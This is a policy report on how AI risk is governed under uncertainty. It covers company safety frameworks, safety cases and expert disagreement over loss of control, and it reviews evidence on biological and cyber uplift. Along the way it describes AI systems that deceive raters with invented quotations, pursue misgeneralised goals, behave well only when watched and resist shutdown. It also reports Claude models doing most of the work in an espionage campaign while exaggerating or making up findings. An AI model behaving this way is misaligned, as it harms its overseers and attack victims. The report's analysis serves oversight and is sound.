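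Developers therefore combine safeguards in layers. If three independent layers each stopped half of all attacks, only one attack in eight would get through. But researchers have shown that attackers can design an attack to break each layer in turn, so real layers may let through far more than one in eight.

In the cost example, raising f from 0.5 to 0.875 cuts the cost of acting now from 6 to 2.25, while waiting with a 50% chance of a timely warning would still cost about 5.7. Better safeguards strengthen the case for acting early and better warnings strengthen the case for waiting, so a company that improves both may not change a government's choice much.

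Checking is the weakest step, because the company usually writes the threshold, runs the tests, interprets the results and applies the safeguard itself. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model, and no standardised outside audits of whether companies follow their frameworks.

An if-then commitment normally places the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model is dangerous. The company can carry on until a test shows a problem, so a missing or badly designed test favours release. The 2025 cases partly reversed this, because companies added protections when they could not rule out a danger. Two companies with the same threshold could therefore behave very differently if one requires proof that a model has crossed it and the other requires proof that it has not.

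### Evidence of safety before release

The other remedy places the burden of proof on the developer from the start. Its best-known form is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Regulators already require safety cases for aircraft, medical devices and defence software.

The threshold here is a maximum level of risk, which a public body sets in regulated industries. Some nuclear regulators, for example, make reactor operators estimate the probability of certain accidents and keep it below a fixed limit. This lets outsiders see how much risk the regulator has accepted and argue about it. In AI, companies often decide for themselves how much risk to tolerate, and the 2025 report describes no reliable way to calculate most of the relevant probabilities.

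Besides running tests, the developer then identifies possible hazards, works out how each could lead to harm, and collects evidence that its precautions would prevent this. One possible argument is that the model is too weak to cause an unacceptable outcome. Bengio's team gave the example of a system that could not do so even if someone placed it on unmonitored servers with a great deal of computing power. This argument gets harder to make as models improve. A developer of a more capable model must instead show that its safeguards work or that the model will not misuse its abilities.

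A regulator or another qualified reviewer decides whether the argument holds. If it does not, the developer has to improve the system or keep it off the market. The safeguards are in place before the public gets access, whereas under an if-then commitment they may be added only after a test has found a warning sign. This matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

The reviewer needs enough expertise to find the weak points in a safety case written by people who know the system far better. A safety case may also be thorough about the dangers its writers considered but miss an important one. One proposed remedy is for an outside team to write a "risk case", which sets out how the system could cause harm, and for the reviewer to read the two together.

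Researchers also disagree about whether safety cases suit general-purpose AI. The 2025 report notes that computer scientists cannot currently guarantee that an AI system will never do a particular thing. Some researchers have argued that testing may never establish the safety of advanced agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals with little supervision, if those agents can plan far ahead and tell a test from real use. Requiring strict proof of safety might then keep all such agents off the market, including harmless ones, while a looser requirement would let systems through on arguments that nobody could fully check.

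In the cost comparison, requiring evidence of safety is a form of early action, because every developer pays for the evidence, including those whose models would never have caused harm. An if-then commitment is a form of waiting, with a plan that should raise q and shorten the time needed to build a defence. Governments must still choose between the two kinds of error, because the rule only determines which error is more likely when the evidence is unclear.

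Company frameworks often combine the remedies. The company first tests a model for dangerous abilities. If the model crosses a threshold, the company adds safeguards and then analyses the remaining risk or writes a safety case. The burden of proof shifts to the developer at that threshold, so a weak model does not need the full argument. This approach depends on the first test being good enough to identify the models that do.

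### Twelve company frameworks

Written if-then commitments spread quickly. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. At least 12 companies had done so by November 2025, and over half of them had announced their frameworks that year. Not all the signatories had kept the promise by the time of the 2026 report. In that report, Bengio and colleagues compared the existing frameworks and found that the companies' responses to their most serious level of risk differed a good deal.

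| Company | Response to the most serious level of risk in its framework |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Halt further development until safeguards and security meet a set standard |
| Meta | Stop development |
| Amazon | Do not release the model publicly without appropriate safeguards |
| Naver | Do not deploy the system |
| Nvidia | Carry out a detailed risk assessment and get approval from an independent committee |

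Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act on their own. Few deal with harms such as illegal discrimination, and the frameworks give little attention to unlawful surveillance or sexual images made without consent. Unlike aviation and nuclear regulators, companies seldom state a numerical limit on risk. Many frameworks also don't explain how an AI system's abilities might lead to harm, so readers have to infer from a company's promises how much risk it accepts.

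AI companies have kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. A study cited in the Second Key Update found that they had done the most on marking AI-generated content and the least on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Securing the weights is one of the main safeguards that crossing a threshold is supposed to trigger, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring.

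*Second key update* (2025), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' short summary of the November findings, describes companies' implementation of their commitments as mixed and hard for outsiders to verify. The OECD studied 20 organisations that report on their risk management under a G7 scheme and found that few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether the controls they described had worked. Some governments have since made parts of the frameworks compulsory.

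The cost comparison suggests why a voluntary promise may be weaker than a government would like. Suppose a company would pay the whole cost of the measure but bear only a tenth of the harm, with the public bearing the rest. With q at 0.5, acting now would cost the company 1.5 and waiting would cost it 0.8, so it would wait. For society as a whole, acting now would cost less, at 6 compared with 7.55 for waiting. The company could choose to wait without being reckless or mistaken about the danger. Concern for its reputation or for the public would narrow the difference.

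### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter precautions at each higher level. In its original explanation, the company wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

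On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped this pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training a model beyond a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. The new policy allows more flexible responses. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

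Anthropic gave competition and politics as its reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that he saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". In its new policy document, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Mint's *Guardrails off for Anthropic* reported that the company also complained that safety had gained little traction with the US federal government.

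In terms of the cost comparison, Anthropic was arguing that f is small when only one company pauses. If a lone pause prevented 5% of the harm, acting now would cost 10.5 in the example and waiting 9.8, even with q at 0.5. The argument is reasonable for a company that cannot influence its rivals, but every developer can make it about the others. If they all do, nobody pauses, even when they would all prefer a joint pause. An if-then commitment that depends on what competitors do therefore protects the public much less than one that depends only on the danger.

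The old pledge was also less firm than it looked. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, pointed out in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026), that the company had always been able to revise its policy. The text had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that readers could easily have thought the company had bound itself.

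The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, broadly defended the change. Its paper *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it will not keep. It adds that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how other companies react. The reasoning is relevant to governments too, since a government that relies on a false promise may neglect its own defences. On the other hand, a promise that would be damaging to break can put pressure on a company even if the company might eventually break it.

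Suppose warnings come in time 90% of the time, and a government waits because companies have promised to act on them. If companies kept their word only 60% of the time, the effective value of q would fall to 0.54 and waiting would cost about 7.4, compared with 6 for acting now. Waiting would cost less only if companies kept their word more than about 91% of the time. Even a good early warning system is therefore of limited use to a government if companies are free not to act on its warnings.

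Anthropic replaced the pledge mainly with disclosure. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in February, contains a roadmap of safety goals, regular Risk Reports and a procedure for outside review. It also separates what the company recommends for the whole industry from what it promises to do alone. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. This strengthened the checking step, which most frameworks lack, but the February revision had weakened the link between dangerous results and specific responses.

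One goal on Anthropic's roadmap shows the difference between a target and a trigger. Anthropic planned to have an internal method by 1 January 2027 that could find ways round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to do this. It had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' results from April to September. The work is useful, and the goal had a deadline and a test of success, but failure would not have required the company to delay a model, and Anthropic judged the result itself.

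### GPT-6 Astra reaches the top tier

OpenAI's framework had two levels for dangerous abilities. High meant a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical meant it could open up new ones. On 1 September 2026 the company named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber security. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. Two days later OpenAI began a wider release of a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

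The trigger led to a safeguard before general release, and restricting one set of abilities left users with more than withholding the whole model would have. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept its commitment. Under the version of the framework that Bengio and colleagues summarised, OpenAI was to halt further development of a Critical model until its protections met the required standard. Releasing Astra implied that they had, but OpenAI both wrote the standard and judged whether it was met. The split between the two versions of the model also works only while users can't get around the refusals and nobody steals the underlying model.

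### Adding a limit on pace

Thresholds for individual models do little to control how soon the next model arrives. Anthropic acknowledged this in its roadmap of 19 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company wrote that policies to stop the deployment of dangerous models might also need to address the pace of development, and planned to publish a framework for this by mid-January. A slower pace would lengthen the time between the first credible warning and serious harm, but it would raise q only if researchers, companies and governments used that time to gather evidence and build defences.

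In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed putting such limits into law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation, including compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators working inside AI companies. A legal duty would answer the objection that a careful company loses ground to its rivals, at least within the countries that adopted it. Amodei still considered a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

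The company went further than its revised policy seemed to require. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. This was part of what the pledge it had dropped nine months earlier might have required. A pause on general release leaves open the dangers from models that a company trains and uses internally. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and the company's staff can lose track of what it is doing.

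## How the report presented disagreement among experts

Governments deciding whether to act now or wait need some idea of how likely a risk is, but experts on general-purpose AI disagree about that. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al., 2025) describes this disagreement without settling it. The two largest disputes are over how fast AI will improve and whether people could lose control of it.

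### Slow, rapid or extremely rapid

The 2025 International AI Safety Report says that progress over the coming months and years could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid", and that expert opinion and the available evidence support each of these possibilities. It does not define "slow", "rapid" or "extremely rapid", so two experts who both predict "rapid" progress may expect quite different futures.

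Experts agree on much of the background. Each year, developers had been using about four times as much computing power for training, and better techniques had been cutting the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three. If the first trend continued, the largest training runs would use roughly 100 times as much computing power by the end of 2026 as the largest of 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. The International AI Safety Report judged this likely to be feasible, and expected shortages of data, chips, money and local electricity to limit growth after 2030. Experts disagree about how much the extra computing power would improve AI's abilities.

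Experts who expect fast progress rely on "scaling laws", measured relationships between the resources that go into a model and how well it performs. These laws have held as training computation grew a million-fold, and in some cases a billion-fold. More resources have also removed weaknesses that once looked serious. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, could rarely write a coherent paragraph. On MATH, a set of problems ranging from primary-school questions to competition mathematics, the best systems scored about 5% in 2021, and o1 scored 94.8% in 2024.

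Sceptics reply that a model can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. Some models had seen the answers during training. In one study, a model that had learned the sentence "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" could not always say who the ninth Chancellor was. On this view, current methods depend at least partly on memorisation and do not produce common sense, causal reasoning or an understanding of the physical world. Further progress would then need conceptual breakthroughs, which are rare, hard to predict and sometimes slow to work at full scale.

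Scaling laws cannot settle the disagreement, because they are patterns in past data that may not continue beyond the range researchers have measured. They also predict broad scores much better than they predict when a particular ability will appear. However, the International AI Safety Report found that nobody had scientifically established a breakdown in these laws, despite news reports of one.

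Someone who doubts that bigger training runs will help much could still expect rapid progress from inference scaling, which had already improved results in science and programming, or from AI systems that were starting to help with AI research. In one set of experiments, AI agents did better than expert engineers at AI research tasks when both had two hours or less, but worse when both had eight. Experts who expect acceleration can cite the two-hour result, while sceptics can reply that most research projects take much longer than a day.

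Bengio leaned a little towards the faster view in his note on o3, calling the new scores evidence that the pace of AI progress "may remain high or even accelerate". The International AI Safety Report kept the three possible speeds of progress in its main text and referred readers to the note.

### Three views on loss of control

The 2025 report describes three expert views on loss of control: "Some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur", and others consider it a risk of modest likelihood that deserves attention because of its severity. The executive summary applies these views to the next several years, but the summary at the head of the chapter gives no time period. The period matters because an event can be implausible within five years and likely within fifty.

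Experts did agree that the systems of 2024 could not escape human control. To do so, a future system would need abilities such as carrying out long plans on its own, deceiving people and evading oversight, and it would have to use them against its overseers. Nobody knew which combination of abilities would be enough.

The writers set out arguments on both sides without assigning them to the three groups. The table below arranges them by question.

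| Question | Reasons for more concern | Reasons for less concern |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI systems gain the necessary abilities? | Rudimentary forms of several had appeared by late 2024 | Better safeguards would raise the level of ability a system needs |
| Can people train systems towards the right goals? | Complex work is harder for people to judge, and more capable systems may exploit their mistakes | Human feedback has greatly reduced some kinds of bad behaviour, and AI can help people judge |
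| Will good behaviour carry over to new situations? | A system that can tell when people are watching may behave well only then | More feedback and more varied examples usually reduce such errors |
| Does theory predict that systems will resist control? | Most goals are easier to reach when nobody can interfere | Key mathematical models wrongly assume that a system is equally likely to learn any lesson that fits its training |

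Some of these arguments rest on experiments. In one, people under time pressure rated an AI system's summaries, and the system learned to write more convincing but less accurate ones, some with invented quotations that the raters believed were real. In another, researchers rewarded a game-playing system for collecting a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot. In both experiments the system learned something its trainers did not intend, but neither experiment shows a system trying to escape control. The coin experiment also used a narrow system, and the report found little evidence that this kind of error was a major problem in general-purpose AI at the time.

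The theoretical argument can be illustrated by a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. But researchers do not know how to observe a "goal" inside a general-purpose model, or whether the word describes anything there.

The middle group's position combines a forecast with a judgement about what deserves effort. Two experts might both give loss of control a 2% chance, but one might call it implausible while the other wants governments to prepare, because some experts think the outcome could be human extinction. They would disagree only about how bad it would be or how much a small chance of disaster should count. The severity is also uncertain. The International AI Safety Report points out that computer viruses have long spread widely and almost irreversibly without causing the internet to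 collapse.

### How one dispute depends on the other

The 2025 report connects the two disputes. It says that if AI advances extremely rapidly, nobody can rule out that it will gain the abilities needed for loss of control within several years, but if it advances more slowly, it is "unlikely that these capabilities will be developed in the next several years".

A small calculation shows how much follows from this. It is an illustration and does not come from the report. Let x be the chance that progress is extremely rapid. Let a be the chance that the dangerous abilities arrive within several years if it is, and b the chance that they arrive if it is not. Let u be the chance that a system with those abilities then escapes control. The chance of losing control within several years is

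L = u[xa + (1−x)b].

The writers claim that b, the chance of loss of control under slower progress, is small. If b is 5%, an expert who gives extremely rapid progress a 10% chance cannot consistently put the overall chance of loss of control, L, above 14.5%, even if a and u are both 100%. To think loss of control more likely than not, an expert would have to put x, the chance of extremely rapid progress, above 47%. An expert who calls loss of control likely in this period must therefore either give extremely rapid progress at least close to even odds or reject the writers' claim about slower progress.

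Slower progress makes an early loss of control unlikely whatever one believes about how AI systems behave, but extremely rapid progress does not settle the question, because u may still be low. Evidence that AI was improving slowly could therefore bring the three groups close to agreement about the next few years, while evidence of a sudden acceleration would leave most of their disagreement unresolved.

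The link applies only to the next several years, so slow progress may merely postpone the danger. It also applies only to scenarios in which an AI system actively works against its overseers. The chapter also describes a "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions to systems that are too fast or too opaque to supervise. Competition could push companies or governments to do that with systems of fairly modest ability. The chapter discusses these cases only briefly because researchers had studied them much less.

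### Neither numbers nor names

The International AI Safety Report does not give the number of experts who hold each view on the pace of AI progress or on loss of control, so "some experts" could mean a few people or half the field. It also attaches no probabilities to "implausible", "modest" or "likely".

The report seldom identifies the experts whose views it describes. The main text quotes "one founding figure in modern machine learning", who said that "we should not resist succession" by AI, and it attributes the coffee example to "one researcher", who is Stuart Russell, one of the report's senior advisers. A partial exception is the chapter's mention of a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by several hundred researchers and developers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatures show how many people agreed with the statement, but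 not who disagreed.

The report's contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor, who were in the writing group, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, publicly disagree about how much evidence governments should require. The list of contributors gives people's roles but not the chapters they worked on, so readers cannot tell which passages any of them would dispute.

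There are good reasons to present disagreement without counting experts or giving a single figure. Counting experts would have required deciding who qualified, and a sample of AI company staff would probably have given a different answer from a sample of economists. A count would also have measured opinion, in a field where the report described scientific consensus as "still being forged". A single figure for loss of control might have looked like Bengio's own estimate, which would have made it harder to present the report as independent.

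The range also made it easier for people nominated by 30 governments to work on one text. US and Chinese nominees could both accept that experts disagree, whereas an official who endorsed a 10% chance of losing control of AI would have had to explain it at home. This is a guess about motives, but the rules let panel members publish objections, and a more definite text would have given them more to object to.

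In the earlier cost example, a government that gets timely warnings half the time should act early if the risk has more than about a 4% chance of being real. "Modest likelihood" might mean 2% or 20%, so a minister could accept the middle view and still not know whether to act early. Listing three speeds of progress side by side may also suggest that they are equally likely, which the report never claims. The 2024 Interim Report gave a little more detail. Some experts thought a slowdown "by far most likely", which showed that the sceptics were confident, while others thought extremely rapid progress "possible or likely".

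It would also help to know where the experts work. The 2025 report warns that economic incentives may bias the evidence companies collect about their own systems. In 2024, Bengio kept companies out of the drafting to avoid conflicts of interest. For the same reason, a minister should want to know how many of the experts who expect rapid progress work for companies whose investors are funding it.

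Another problem is that some forecasts already assume what governments will do. The Interim Report explained that experts often disagree about risks because they have different expectations about what steps society will take against them and how well those steps will work. For example, an expert may call loss of control implausible because they expect regulators to require strong safeguards. A minister who reads only "implausible" might then decide the safeguards are unnecessary. Asking each expert for two estimates, one with a safeguard in place and one without, would avoid the confusion. The 2025 report instead attributed the dispute over loss of control partly to the difficulty of interpreting the evidence and extrapolating from it.

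### Ireland's objection

Both entries in the Interim Report's section on differing views came from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, who was Ireland's nominee on the panel.

Seoighe thought the general tone "excessively negative". He accepted that the text described the future of AI as open, but he worried that its language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever people did, and that this might weaken its effect on policymakers. In his other entry, he asked for more on what generative AI does to education, democratic processes and the circulation of information, and on the regulations that could reduce those harms. He also wanted future editions to cover pre-release assessments of a system's effects on human rights, and called their absence a significant omission.

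Neither entry disputes the range of views on pace or on loss of control. The complaint about tone is still relevant to the evidence dilemma, because a government that believes the outcome is bleak either way has no reason to choose carefully between acting and waiting. A passage in the key findings of the 2025 report could serve as an answer. It warns that uncertainty "can evoke fatalism" and says that the decisions of societies and governments will determine what happens. The Interim Report had already made the second point, so the passage may not be a response to Seoighe.

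He was still Ireland's nominee for the 2025 report. The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no section on differing views. The Chair may have resolved every objection during drafting, or members with remaining doubts may not have thought them worth recording. The lack of a recorded dissent is therefore weak evidence that 33 people agreed.

### Scenarios and forecasts in 2026

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues kept the wide range of possible speeds of AI progress and wrote that there was "little expert consensus" on which was most likely. But they replaced the undefined labels with four OECD scenarios for 2030, each with a historical comparison.

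| Scenario | What AI systems can do in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants on longer tasks, without a robust ability to learn new skills | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
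| Progress continues | Complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer, with people setting the direction | The steady doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at mental work, though still mostly behind them in physical work | DNA sequencing between 2000 and 2020 |

Governments can plan around these descriptions, and experts can say which is closest to their own view. All four are "plausible", and the OECD's analysis, as summarised in the report, gives none a probability. The authors conclude that planning for several scenarios is essential. This is easier when one measure is useful in all of them, as better testing would be, than when the scenarios call for opposite choices. The report notes that rules written for rapid adoption of AI may be premature, while rules that assume slow adoption may be inadequate.

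The 2026 edition also includes some numerical forecasts. It cites a Forecasting Research Institute study in which experts gave AI models an even chance of solving 55% of the undergraduate-level problems on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics questions, by 2027 and 75% of them by 2030. Readers can check these forecasts against published scores, unlike a description such as "rapid".

A pilot study that came closer to the main dispute asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of predicting events. In scenarios where AI systems did better than human researchers on month-long projects, the forecasters' estimate rose to 18%. This presumably refers to the superforecasters, since the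 experts' estimate was already higher.

If six years of progress in two years counts as extremely rapid, these figures can be used in the calculation above. With b still at 5%, the highest possible chance of losing control within several years is 24% using the experts' median and about 13% using the superforecasters'. The actual estimates would be lower, because both ceilings assume that progress this fast is certain to produce dangerous abilities and that any system with them escapes. In the earlier cost example, a government whose warnings come in time nine times out of ten should act early only if the chance is above about 17%. Because the superforecasters' ceiling is below that threshold, a government using their figure could decide to wait without resolving any argument about how AI systems behave, but one using the experts' figure would have to consider those arguments.

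A pilot study is limited evidence for this. A median also hides the spread of opinion, and a group with a median of 20% may include many people who would say 60%. Even so, a government can tell from the numbers, but not from the verbal range, which disagreement would change its decision.

The 2026 report is less specific than the 2025 edition about how experts disagree on loss of control. It describes two groups of experts instead of three. One group considers the scenarios implausible, and the other considers them likely enough to "merit attention due to their high potential severity". The second group includes both people who think loss of control is probable and people who think it is a remote possibility worth guarding against. The 2026 chapter also defines loss of control more broadly, to include cases where people could regain control but only at extreme cost. An expert could therefore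 give a higher probability in 2026 than in 2025 without having changed their mind about AI.

The reasons for the disagreement are clearer than before. Some of those who find catastrophe implausible believe that AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities. Others believe that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, which depends on somebody doing the monitoring. The International AI Safety Report also traces the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them. A system that can move money or control part of a power grid could do far more damage than the same system without that access. Governments do not have to wait for experts to agree about where AI will be used, because they can decide what their own AI systems may access.

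## How the evidence on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks changed

The evidence dilemma rests on the premise that evidence about an AI risk arrives after the ability that creates it. Biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control can be used to test this premise, because the International AI Safety Report assessed all three in January 2025 and again in February 2026, and there have been many developments since.

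The check involves two delays, because evidence can lag behind a capability and still arrive before anyone uses that capability to do harm. In the notation used earlier, a long E does no damage if R exceeds E by enough time to build a defence.

### Biology: good plans, untested hands

The most worrying biological evidence in 2025 was that evaluators preferred plans by OpenAI's o1 for reproducing known biological threats to plans by experts with PhDs 72% of the time. o1's plans included details that the evaluators could not find online. OpenAI then raised its rating of the model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". However, OpenAI had not tested whether o1 helped novices, and Bengio's team found no published study of how well novices did laboratory work with AI instructions. AI instructions also often left out safety warnings, such as a warning that a step would produce something explosive.

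By the 2026 edition, AI systems matched or beat experts on many tests of relevant knowledge. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. There was still little evidence about what people could do with this help, and Bengio and colleagues called it "mixed". A recent Anthropic study had found that AI gave substantial help with harmless stand-ins for the task of acquiring a biological weapon, while earlier studies had found little or no effect. Laws and treaties limit how close researchers can come to the real task. A further study, funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had not yet reported its results.

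Two weeks later, a trial with funding from the Forum was published, probably the one they meant. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience to work alone in a Massachusetts laboratory for eight weeks. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

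Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff judging the results did not know who had used AI. The main measure, chosen in advance, was whether a participant completed the three central tasks.

Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). People had worried that the AI group's number would be higher.

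The researchers then combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. The estimated chance that AI helped at all was about 86%. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and those in it who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner.

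### Why the trial settles little about later models

The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks, but too few people succeeded for a trial of this size to detect an effect reliably. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have detected it only about 36% of the time, so its failure to find a doubling is weak evidence that there was none.

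The study also tested models that companies have since replaced. Participants began in June 2025 with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. They got access to GPT-5 six weeks later and to Claude Opus 4.1 with four days left. The paper came out in February 2026, about six months after the last session.

Whether better models would change the result depends on what held the novices back. Some problems came from the AI models, which in one task often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials. A better model might avoid those errors. Other problems came from the lab work itself, such as keeping samples free of contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to watch someone do the work. A model that writes better text would help less with that, although one that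 could watch through a camera and correct mistakes might help a lot.

The participants were not skilled users of AI either. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. A determined attacker might try harder, but the participants who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least, so trying harder may not be enough. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would, so a real attempt would be harder. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

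Another experiment found a much larger effect in work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices had more time for at least some of the work. The study was small, with groups of 10 and 47 participants.

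The models came from the same period as those in the laboratory trial, so the two results together suggest that the remaining difficulty was mostly in turning good answers into successful laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues also found that AI models working alone often outscored novices using them. The novices were not getting everything the models could offer, and people could get more from the same models with practice.

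A researcher who worked on the laboratory trial explained why it was run in a post published by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems. Models had begun to outperform biology experts on tests in early 2025, but nobody knew whether they could help a novice do laboratory work that would otherwise be out of reach. It took about a year to get a partial answer, and by then the same question applied to newer models.

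That is a long delay, but AI is not publicly known to have enabled a biological attack, so the evidence on this risk has so far come before the harm. Companies added precautionary safeguards in 2025 without waiting for the trial.

Skeptics of the risk can point out that the largest experiment of its kind found no significant effect, even with filters off, and that its best estimate excludes an uplift much above 2.6-fold. For comparison, forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The 2025 models probably fell well short of a fivefold uplift.

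The trial does not settle the risk from 2026 models, and no laboratory trial of those models seems to have appeared by October. It also looked only at novices, and Bengio and colleagues describe an open debate about whether AI helps novices or experts more. A trained biologist who saves months of work may be more dangerous than a beginner who gets a little further before failing. One hopeful sign is that the forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved noticeably closer together after they saw the trial's inconclusive results and one another's forecasts.

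### Cyber: from assistant to attacker

In 2025, the International AI Safety Report described AI as a growing but limited help to hackers. On tests drawn from a US government competition, o1 found 79% of the software flaws, and GPT-4o, released four months earlier, found 21%. But models working without guidance failed every hacking exercise that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. Hackers working for governments were using AI for tasks such as translating technical papers and fixing errors in their code. No published system had broken into a real network on its own.

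The evidence on cyber risk changed because of an actual attack. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that hackers had used its Claude models against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state and estimated that the models had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. After noticing the activity in September, the company closed the accounts and warned the organisations it could identify.

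If human labour limits an attacker, a group that does only 10–20% of the work itself could run five to ten times as many operations with the same staff. That is an upper estimate, since the remaining work may be the hardest part. Anthropic also reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so people had to check them. Outsiders largely have to trust the 80–90% figure, because it comes from Anthropic, whose models the hackers used.

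The International AI Safety Report 2026 includes the episode and notes that nobody had reported an attack that AI carried out from start to finish. The AI systems it reviewed lost track of long operations and could not recover from simple errors. Their abilities were also uneven, with one system placing in the top 3% in a contest for high-school students but solving none of the problems in a professional one.

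That assessment was soon out of date. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed a simulated attack on a computer network from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10.

Twenty attempts are too few to measure the improvement. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would still lead by at least this much nearly one time in five. It is much clearer that an ability missing from the evidence in the February report existed by April. The report covered research published before December 2025, and a few months were enough to make an important sentence in it out of date.

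A 30% success rate is more worrying if an attacker can try again. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 83%, and at a 60% rate it is 99%. But a failed attack on a real company may alert its security staff, who can then block the next one. A simulation may also leave out some of what makes real networks difficult to attack, such as people watching for intruders. This is the main reason for a sceptic to discount the result. Those who are more worried can reply that many organisations have no such staff, and that Bengio's team expected hospitals and small firms, among others, to be slow to adopt AI for defence.

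Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws in their own software and may be able to repair them before attackers exploit them. So the tests show what AI can do to a network, but not whether attackers or defenders gain more.

Real-world statistics don't settle that question either. Attacks that exploit people's login details and identities rose by 32% in the first half of 2025, which may partly reflect the use of AI but may also reflect better detection. Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI's effect on the overall number and severity of attacks was uncertain. More years of the same statistics might not resolve the uncertainty, because they rarely record whether an attacker used AI.

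Evidence of real cyber misuse came after the harm had started, but a test provided evidence of a more autonomous ability before any known attack of that kind by criminals or spies. The most visible company response was OpenAI's limit on GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities.

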